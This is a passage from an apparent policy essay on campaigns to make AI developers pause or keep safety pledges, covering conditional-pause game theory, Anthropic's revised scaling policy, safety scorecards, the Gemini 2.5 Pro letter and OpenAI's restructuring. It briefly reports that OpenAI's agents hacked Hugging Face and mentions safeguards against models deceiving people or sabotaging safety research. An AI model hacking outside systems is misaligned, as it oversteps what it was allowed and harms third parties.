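It also needs executives who see some benefit in stopping. A chief executive who thinks the race may end in catastrophe would count the reduced danger as a gain, so C might be negative for him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when an interviewer raised the idea of a collective pause in January 2026. Financial Express found the remark on Stop the AI Race's website and noted in July that the companies had not replied directly to the group's demand.

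Signing the promise is much cheaper than keeping it. Suppose the company thinks there is only a 5% chance that all its rivals will sign and then stop. Signing then has an expected cost of $47.5 million (5% of $950 million), just under the $50 million the campaign threatens to cost it, so it signs. But each new signature makes a pause more likely, and the last company to sign faces the full $950 million because its signature starts the pause. The first signatures are therefore likely to be the easiest to get and to reveal the least about what the signatories would do. They would still be useful, since each one weakens the remaining companies' excuse.

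A developer will pause only if it believes that the others will pause too and that they trust it to do the same. If all the developers would rather pause together than race, and fear only pausing alone, public promises could be enough. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If a developer would most like to continue while its rivals pause, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to check that it keeps its word.

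Trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a developer gives each of four rivals a 90% chance of keeping its word, and treats those chances as independent, the chance that all four do is 66%. With eight rivals it is 43%. In practice, companies watch one another closely, so a pause that visibly held for a month might raise all of these chances at once, and catching one company cheating might sharply lower them.

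If verification is weak, L again adds to the expected cost of pausing. In the example, a 10% chance that rivals secretly carry on adds $380 million. Fast detection reduces this cost, because a company that learns of cheating within a few weeks can restart before it has lost much. Inspectors who could find large training runs might still miss small experiments that improve training methods, or struggle to tell whether a company was updating an old model or building a new one.

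People working inside the companies could see more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers admit outside evaluators and give them the same sort of access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with some. In principle, such evaluators could also confirm that a company had stopped training.

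Foreign developers are the biggest difficulty. Trazzi's condition gives every major lab in the world a veto. A Chinese company has little to fear from a march in San Francisco, so its q × H is almost zero. A developer with state backing may not need customers, and its government may want the most capable models for its army. If such a developer refuses to stop, the condition is not met, and the American companies can carry on without breaking a promise.

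Campaigners could narrow the condition to companies close enough to catch up. If American developers were a year ahead of China, they could then stop for some months without losing their lead, and restrictions on chip exports might let them stop for longer. Amodei wants the United States to keep those restrictions while it negotiates with China on safety. But a pause that depends on a deal with China requires campaigners to persuade governments, which many of them had hoped to avoid.

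Amodei has also rejected the idea more fundamentally. In November 2026 he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". A conditional pause is a fair answer to the first claim, which is mostly about L, but the second is about C. He expects great benefits from AI and thinks companies can build it safely, so he would count a pause as a loss even if the whole world joined in. Rewording the condition therefore won't change his mind. Campaigners would have to convince him that companies can't build AI safely, in which case, he says, Anthropic would stop.

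### Companies and states compared

The weapons campaigns took years to win over governments, but some companies gave in after receiving only a letter. Lowe's, the home improvement chain, agreed to RAN's timber demands before RAN ran any of the advertisements it had prepared.

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| What others can withdraw | Custom, labour, investment, goodwill | Votes, the approval of other governments |
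| Who decides | A chief executive and a board | Ministers, legislators, courts, armed forces |
| Speed | Sometimes days | Usually years |
| Reach | The company's own operations, and perhaps its suppliers | Everyone in its territory |
| Durability | Until managers change their minds | Until lawmakers repeal the law or the state leaves the treaty |
| Enforcement | Campaigners, journalists and sometimes investors | Inspectors and courts at home, but often only other states' disapproval abroad |
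| Replacement by rivals | A competitor can take over the customers | Nobody takes over the territory, but an enemy may gain an advantage |

Campaigners can also put pressure on a company through its customers. Boise Cascade sold timber and was little known to the public, so RAN went first to Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's. After these customers promised to stop selling products from old-growth forests, Boise Cascade agreed to stop logging those forests. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) credits this method with exposing a large new set of companies to pressure. Campaigners have fewer ways to put indirect pressure on a defence ministry.

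Replacement by competitors matters more in AI than in timber. If one of five AI developers stopped, its customers could move to another within days, and so could many of its researchers. When Boise Cascade left a forest unlogged, someone else could log it only with permission.

The state also affects the companies' side of the bargain. It can be a developer's customer, protector and regulator at once:

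- As a customer, it can reduce H by replacing the sales that a boycott takes away.
- As a protector, it can shield the company from stricter local laws, or treat it as a national asset in a race with China.
- As a regulator, it can do the company more harm than any boycott.

American officials sometimes keep their distance from unpopular companies. McDonnell et al. found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of a company's donations, Congress less often invited it to appear, and it won fewer government contracts. A company can therefore lose contracts and influence in Washington even if a campaign barely affects its sales. This is less clear for an AI developer whose models the Pentagon thinks it needs.

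Governments can also punish companies for restraint. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and in March 2026 it was under a government ban. For a developer in that position, refusing military work has a large C, which the government imposes and protesters cannot remove.

### When a concession leads to a law

DuPont is an example of a company that came to want regulation, in its case of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The account in *What does it take to ban a thing?* is thinly sourced, since its author read only one article on each ban it covers. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they accounted for only 3% of its sales. American business opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont had developed substitutes and stood to gain from a law that made its competitors switch too. The United States then led the push for a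 ban. Consumer boycotts of products containing CFCs had already helped by shrinking the market.

In the model's terms, a law reduces L because it makes rivals comply too. Companies that have already paid C have the most reason to want such a law. Unlike DuPont, AI developers have no substitute to sell, so they are less likely to support a ban, though they might still support a law that slowed everyone equally.

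A concession can also make a law less likely. Baron and Diermeier describe the industry-wide changes that follow a successful campaign as private regulation, which can replace government regulation. In one version of their theory, a company can avoid a campaign by making less than half the change that activists would have demanded, if the activists can be trusted to leave it alone afterwards. An AI developer could similarly adopt a modest safety policy and tell legislators that it had dealt with the problem.

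Campaigners should check how much a concession costs the company and whether its competitors have made it too. A company that has accepted an expensive limit its competitors have not has a reason to lobby for a law that binds them too. Lobbyists can cite a cheap limit that the whole industry has adopted as evidence that no law is necessary.

Anthropic has recently acted more like a company that wants legislation. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require outside testing, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of AI development. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on that pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These are proposals, and it is much easier for a company to support a law in an essay than to obey one.

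Campaigners can also press companies and governments at the same time. In Indonesia in the 1990s, American government pressure helped double the minimum wage while activists campaigned against factories that supplied foreign brands. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* finds that the two together raised real wages by 50%, but that figure does not show which contributed more.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

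Anthropic's safety policy is the best test so far of how long a developer's promise lasts. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic first made this commitment in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This requirement applied regardless of what its rivals were doing.

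On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes its promises to delay depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those that could fit two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
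- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Campaigners worry most about this situation, and Anthropic considered it likely enough to prepare for. The company also warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether it was in that situation.

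The new policy partly overlaps with Trazzi's demand. If every other developer credibly stopped, Anthropic would be in the lead, and it has promised to hold back a highly capable model in that case unless it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. Trazzi wants it to stop even if it can make that argument.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but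 it said that would have undermined the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for admitting the retreat.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview quoted by PC Gamer. Semafor reports that a board member wrote that the new policy allowed flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to get free. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when competition becomes intense gives little protection against competitive pressure.

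Critics also argue that Anthropic helps to create the race it cites. Amodei hopes that a careful company at the front will pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that the standard at Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. If he is right, the companies are partly responsible for L, since each one's refusal to stop gives the others a reason to continue. Anthropic can answer that its rivals would have raced anyway. That may be true of OpenAI and Google, which were building advanced AI before Anthropic existed, but it is hard to know how fast they would have gone without it.

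The pledge lasted two years and five months, and Anthropic dropped it before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very difficult. Nobody outside the company could enforce it. Anthropic's board could approve a new policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the consequence was some bad press.

Other parts of the policy lasted better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish theirs. The voluntary policy therefore helped lead to law, but by Anthropic's account, these laws require companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, which is a much weaker requirement than a duty to pause.

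Anthropic slowed down without having promised to. In April 2026 it had clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit. On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Scripps News reports that no particular safety problem had prompted the six-week delay and that Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic alone decides when the delays end, but they are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a real C and L when its rivals have not agreed to stop.

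## Public letters, scorecards and published evidence

Anthropic faced little more than some bad press for dropping its pledge to pause. Campaigners who rely on publicity try to make the consequences of such decisions more serious and to tell the company how to end them. They look for a standard that the company has already accepted, so that it can't dismiss it as an activist's opinion. They document a breach with dates and sources, and publish it in a form that a reporter can check in an afternoon or a legislator can quote in a debate. Then they ask for a specific remedy, so that everyone can see whether the company provides it.

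A volunteer can compare AI developers' safety promises with the dates of their model releases because both are public. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, needed court papers to trace the suppliers of landmine parts.

### The pause letter and its successors

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It also recommended independent audits before large training runs and official tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

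No major developer agreed to pause. Sam Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have done part of what the letter asked without conceding anything. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after he signed. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute acknowledged that companies had instead spent heavily on infrastructure to train even larger systems.

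The letter proposed a specific remedy, but the remedy was not based on an accepted standard, since no company had promised to stop at GPT-4. Outsiders would also have struggled to document a breach, because the institute suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it, and companies did not have to publish that figure.

Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of existing AI systems, thought the letter sensationalised a science-fiction scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite one. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. Its defenders can point out that governments began to treat AI as urgent that year, and that Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November. Nobody can say how much the letter contributed, because ChatGPT had already made AI a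 political subject.

The demands changed in later letters. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement required nothing of them, which probably made it easier to sign, but campaigners have quoted it as an admission ever since. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition with conditions for ending it, in place of the earlier six-month limit. PauseAI's letter of August 2025 was much narrower, concerning only one company, one model and one written promise.

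### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also grades developers. Its first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C and five other companies a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Max Tegmark told the magazine that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". But letter grades are well suited to shaming, because readers need no technical knowledge to understand an F. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, suggested that technology companies would not be proud of their grades in a later edition.

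The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include military work, whistleblower protection, payments to people who find flaws, and scores on outside safety benchmarks.

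The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A to F, against a fixed standard. They chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered survey |
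|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

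The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its discussion of the results.

A company with a bad grade could also object to who is marking it. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's superintelligence statement. Russell, who sits on the panel, signed both that statement and the pause letter. Another panellist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which fought OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Revanur marked OpenAI more harshly than the other reviewers did.

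Other groups also publish ratings. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch compares what developers do to prevent catastrophes, although he last updated it in September 2025. Stanford researchers scored developers on openness in 2023 and 2024. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence on frameworks, as well as Stein-Perlman's list of safety research, so its agreement with their ratings is weaker confirmation than it looks.

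It is hard to show that a grade changed any company's conduct. The most promising case is Meta, which rose from a failing grade in 2024 to a D+ by 2026, partly by publishing a more detailed safety framework. But Meta was one of five developers that published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, and a legal deadline is a stronger reason to publish than a grade. xAI answered earlier surveys but later stopped.

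The evidence that the Index had an effect is stronger for its survey than for its grades. Meta and Google DeepMind have not published whistleblowing policies, but they disclosed some details of their arrangements through the survey, so the Index itself made them slightly more open.

Grades may matter more to a company's customers than to its executives. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the results to business readers as a question about suppliers, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A hospital choosing between Anthropic and Mistral could reasonably consider the gap of more than two grade points between them, but it would learn much less from the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

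### Dossiers and promise trackers

*The OpenAI Files* gathers evidence against a single company, whereas a scorecard briefly compares many. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another American watchdog, published it as a website in June 2025. It collected corporate documents, press reports and former employees' statements about OpenAI's restructuring, its leaders' integrity, its safety practices and its conflicts of interest. It showed, for example, that OpenAI had once capped investors' profits and now planned to lift the cap.

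Most of the material in The OpenAI Files was already public, but the collection made it easier to use while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. The Files did not cause OpenAI's largest retreat on that plan, since the company had already said in May that its nonprofit would keep control. Critics selected the material to make a case against the company, so a fair reader would want OpenAI's explanation of each item before judging it.

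According to the UK government, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The Midas Project set up a public tracker to check whether the companies kept their commitments. The easiest one to check was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, because it had a deadline and anyone could see whether the document existed.

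By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai had not, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both had signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu, and their frameworks were more than a year overdue. The Index still gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing safety commitments.

Campaigners find it harder to track a promise when they can't tell from a company's website whether it has been kept. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, for example, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's testing body this access.

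### The Gemini 2.5 Pro campaign

PauseAI's campaign over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the method closely, and it began with the Seoul text. In AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Paragraph VIII adds that they will explain "how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, help to assess the risks. Neither promise has a deadline. The words "if at all" arguably close a loophole rather than open one, because a company that uses no outside testers still has to say so.

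The dates, mostly from TIME, were as follows:

- 25 March 2025: Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a safety report. Within days it offers the model to all its free users.
- 2 April: A spokesperson tells Fortune (2025) that a report is "forthcoming".
- 16 April: Google publishes a model card, a short document on how a developer built and tested a model. It says little about safety.
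- 28 April: Google adds 17 pages of test results. They mention outside testers but do not name them.
- Late June: Google publishes a longer technical report.
- 29 August: PauseAI's British branch publishes its letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had explained the delay in April. She said that the company had already run safety tests, and that it gave experimental models a limited release to collect feedback before a full launch, when it would publish the card. That is a poor defence for a product offered to hundreds of millions of people, though it would be a fair one for a trial with a few thousand users.

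PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including Des Browne, two bishops, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with dates. A company could do all of this without delaying any product, so refusing would have been hard to justify on grounds of cost.

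PauseAI UK's choice of Google drew criticism, because other companies had done worse. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it at the end of August. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said his group had picked Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British politicians' opinions carry more weight with it than they would with xAI's Elon Musk.

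Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the March release, and it named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers. Google had avoided the question about AISI when reporters asked in the spring.

That disclosure is the campaign's clearest result, and it also strengthened part of the complaint. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* accuses Google of breaking the spirit of the first commitment, on assessing risks, and explicitly breaking paragraph VIII. The second accusation is more convincing, since Google went five months without saying whether a government had tested the model. Google says it ran its own tests before release, and the Seoul text requires companies to consider outside results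 only "as appropriate", which weakens the accusation about risk assessment.

Google reported faster when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, with a safety report available on launch day, as The Stack noted. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. It also describes outside tests by unnamed "third party evaluator(s)". In a review on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called it disappointing how little readers learned about these tests. Google did name Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode in its launch publicity, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

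The parliamentarians had asked for a timetable, and publishing on launch day serves most of the same purpose, though Google could abandon the practice more easily than a public promise. PauseAI can claim only part of the credit for the improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter, so Google may already have been speeding up after the bad press in April. European rules for general-purpose AI models also began to apply in August, and the Gemini 3 report refers to Google's "systemic risk assessment", which uses a term from those rules. Journalists, lawmakers in Brussels and PauseAI were all pushing in the same direction, and the surviving evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

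### How exposure can backfire

Groups that judge companies by their documents may end up rewarding long, detailed reports even if the tests they describe are poor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier Index, notes how detailed each company's test reports are and mentions that one alignment assessment ran to 30 pages. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

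The July 2026 Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and the same month OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had identified the relevant weakness, but the grade alone did not show it. They had noted that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's models only after a period of broad use inside the company, and they had told OpenAI to assess the risks of such use beforehand.

One defence of the Index is that documents are often the only evidence outsiders can get, and that good ones do not guarantee a good grade. The companies that disclosed the most still got no better than a D+ for existential safety. xAI failed the domain on current harms largely because its chatbot had reportedly produced sexual images of children, and no policy document could make up for that.

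It is harder to prove that a company has broken a promise when the promise is vague. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight Seoul paragraphs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that the company will involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google to decide when that is. Campaigners can respond by challenging the wording itself. PauseAI did so when it asked for a definition of deployment, and the Index's reviewers do so when they mark companies down for danger thresholds without numbers.

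Companies may also respond to exposure by promising less. Critics can measure a developer against any detailed commitment it publishes, but they can't accuse DeepSeek of breaking the commitments made in Seoul, because it didn't sign them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. This is what we would expect if companies feared exposure, but it doesn't show that fear of exposure was the cause. The reasons Anthropic gave, such as competition, would have applied even without public scrutiny.

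Scorecards partly correct the incentive to make no promises. A complaint about a broken promise can only hurt a company that made one, but the Index gives low marks to companies that promise nothing, and DeepSeek received an F. A company that weakens its pledges can also expect more bad publicity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the weakened pledges, rather than the grades, in its headline. But for a company that fears losing a race, such publicity almost certainly does no more harm than keeping the pledge would.

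Campaigners could use the Seoul text to challenge this retreat. In Paragraph IV, companies commit, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The paragraph makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the text, and campaigners could argue that a pledge which depends on competitors' behaviour breaks this commitment. The companies would probably point to the introduction, which allows their approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes in public. Because they set their own thresholds, a company that wanted to release a dangerous model could also raise its threshold instead of breaking the promise.

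## Courts, regulators and local permits

A developer that raises its own danger threshold breaks no law, so campaigners can only complain. A court can fine a company or order it to stop, but to get such a ruling campaigners have to turn their moral objection into a legal claim, which is nearly always narrower. People who fear superintelligence may end up arguing about who appoints a board of directors. A judge can decide whether OpenAI's directors broke a duty under charity law or whether the company misled its customers, but not whether it deserves the public's trust.

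### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its founding document rules out private gain. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI capped investors' profits, promised the nonprofit everything above the cap, and gave the nonprofit the right to govern any AGI.

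A charity's directors have a legal duty to pursue its purpose, and state officials enforce that duty on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in his state, even if the charity comes from another state, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These two elected officials could therefore take OpenAI to court over its structure.

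In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand its operations to a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would get shares in the corporation and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October. California had asked on 6 December what would happen to assets that OpenAI had "irrevocably dedicated" to charity, according to The Markup (2025).

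### The two coalitions

In April 2025 more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt OpenAI's planned for-profit transition. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) names LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation as the leaders. The coalition objected that a few investors and senior employees would get the benefits of AI that OpenAI had promised to everyone. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

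A second group published a letter the same month under the name Not For Private Gain. More than 30 people signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as Fortune reported. They asked the attorneys general to demand answers from OpenAI and to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argues as follows:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is that AGI should benefit humanity. Building AGI is only a means to that end.
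2. Controlling a leading AI company is the nonprofit's best way of pursuing this purpose.
3. No amount of money would serve the purpose as well as control does.
4. Directors who gave up control would therefore breach their duty.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a charity with tens of billions of dollars could fund a lot of safety research, and control of OpenAI would be worth little if the company ran out of money and fell behind. The signatories' best reply was Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that nonprofit control and the profit cap kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The company had not publicly explained why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

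The letter also pointed out that, under OpenAI's plan, only shareholders could have sued over how the new company balanced profit against its mission, and most shareholders want more profit.

OpenAI was also short of time. It had just raised $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, which could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not change its structure by the end of the year. A long review could therefore have cost OpenAI money even if neither state sued.

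On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The letter's organisers said the new plan might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had given too few details to judge it (Not For Private Gain, 2025).

### What the campaigners got

The attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to object to the restructuring, on 20 conditions by the campaigners' count. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the original plan:

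| What campaigners wanted to keep | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit controls the business | No | It appoints the directors and can block a release on safety grounds |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
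| Most directors are independent | No promise | Yes, but the business's own board decides who is independent |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI stops competing with, and helps, a careful rival that is close to building AGI | No promise | The promise stays in OpenAI's charter but is missing from the new company's certificate of incorporation |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No, but the nonprofit owns 26%, worth about $130 billion, and may receive more shares |

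The power to block a release is the most valuable item in the table. A committee of the nonprofit can use it even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee is not allowed to consider shareholders' interests when it does so. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The states required only that a second director serve on the nonprofit's board alone within a year. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never been known to impose its values on the business.

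The promise to help a rival is weaker than it sounds. Delaware says the company will use the charter's principles, while California's agreement requires the company to "publish" the charter. The nonprofit's right to extra shares may also discourage caution, because it depends on the company's value rising at least tenfold within 15 years.

OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its boards' legal duties, and to give the state 21 days' notice before moving. These terms have little to do with charity, and an attorney general who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that experts worry the business could still end up controlling the nonprofit.

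Even so, the result was a substantial improvement on the original plan, as the campaigners said. They didn't start the inquiries, which began months before their letters, but they gave the attorneys general a detailed legal argument and a list of safeguards, several of which reappear among the conditions. The two officials had the power to object, and OpenAI needed their answer before it could safely go ahead.

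### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit over the same change was less successful. He accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity he had helped fund. In December 2024, Encode asked to file a brief supporting him, and OpenAI later used the case to subpoena several of its nonprofit critics.

On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and the jurors decided that any harm to him was older than that. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk had wanted the court to undo the restructuring and said he would appeal. The October settlement remains in effect.

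### When a safety framework becomes law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers can now be fined for breaking safety commitments that were voluntary in 2025.

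A month later, The Midas Project made what may be the first serious accusation under the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

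OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working independently. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

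The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. OpenAI could have changed the framework before releasing the model. Instead, it explained its reading of the framework in a report published with the model. But the dispute also shows that vague wording can protect a company in law as well as in public argument.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not do so. Attorney General Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as the grounds and does not mention SB 53.

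### Families and chatbots

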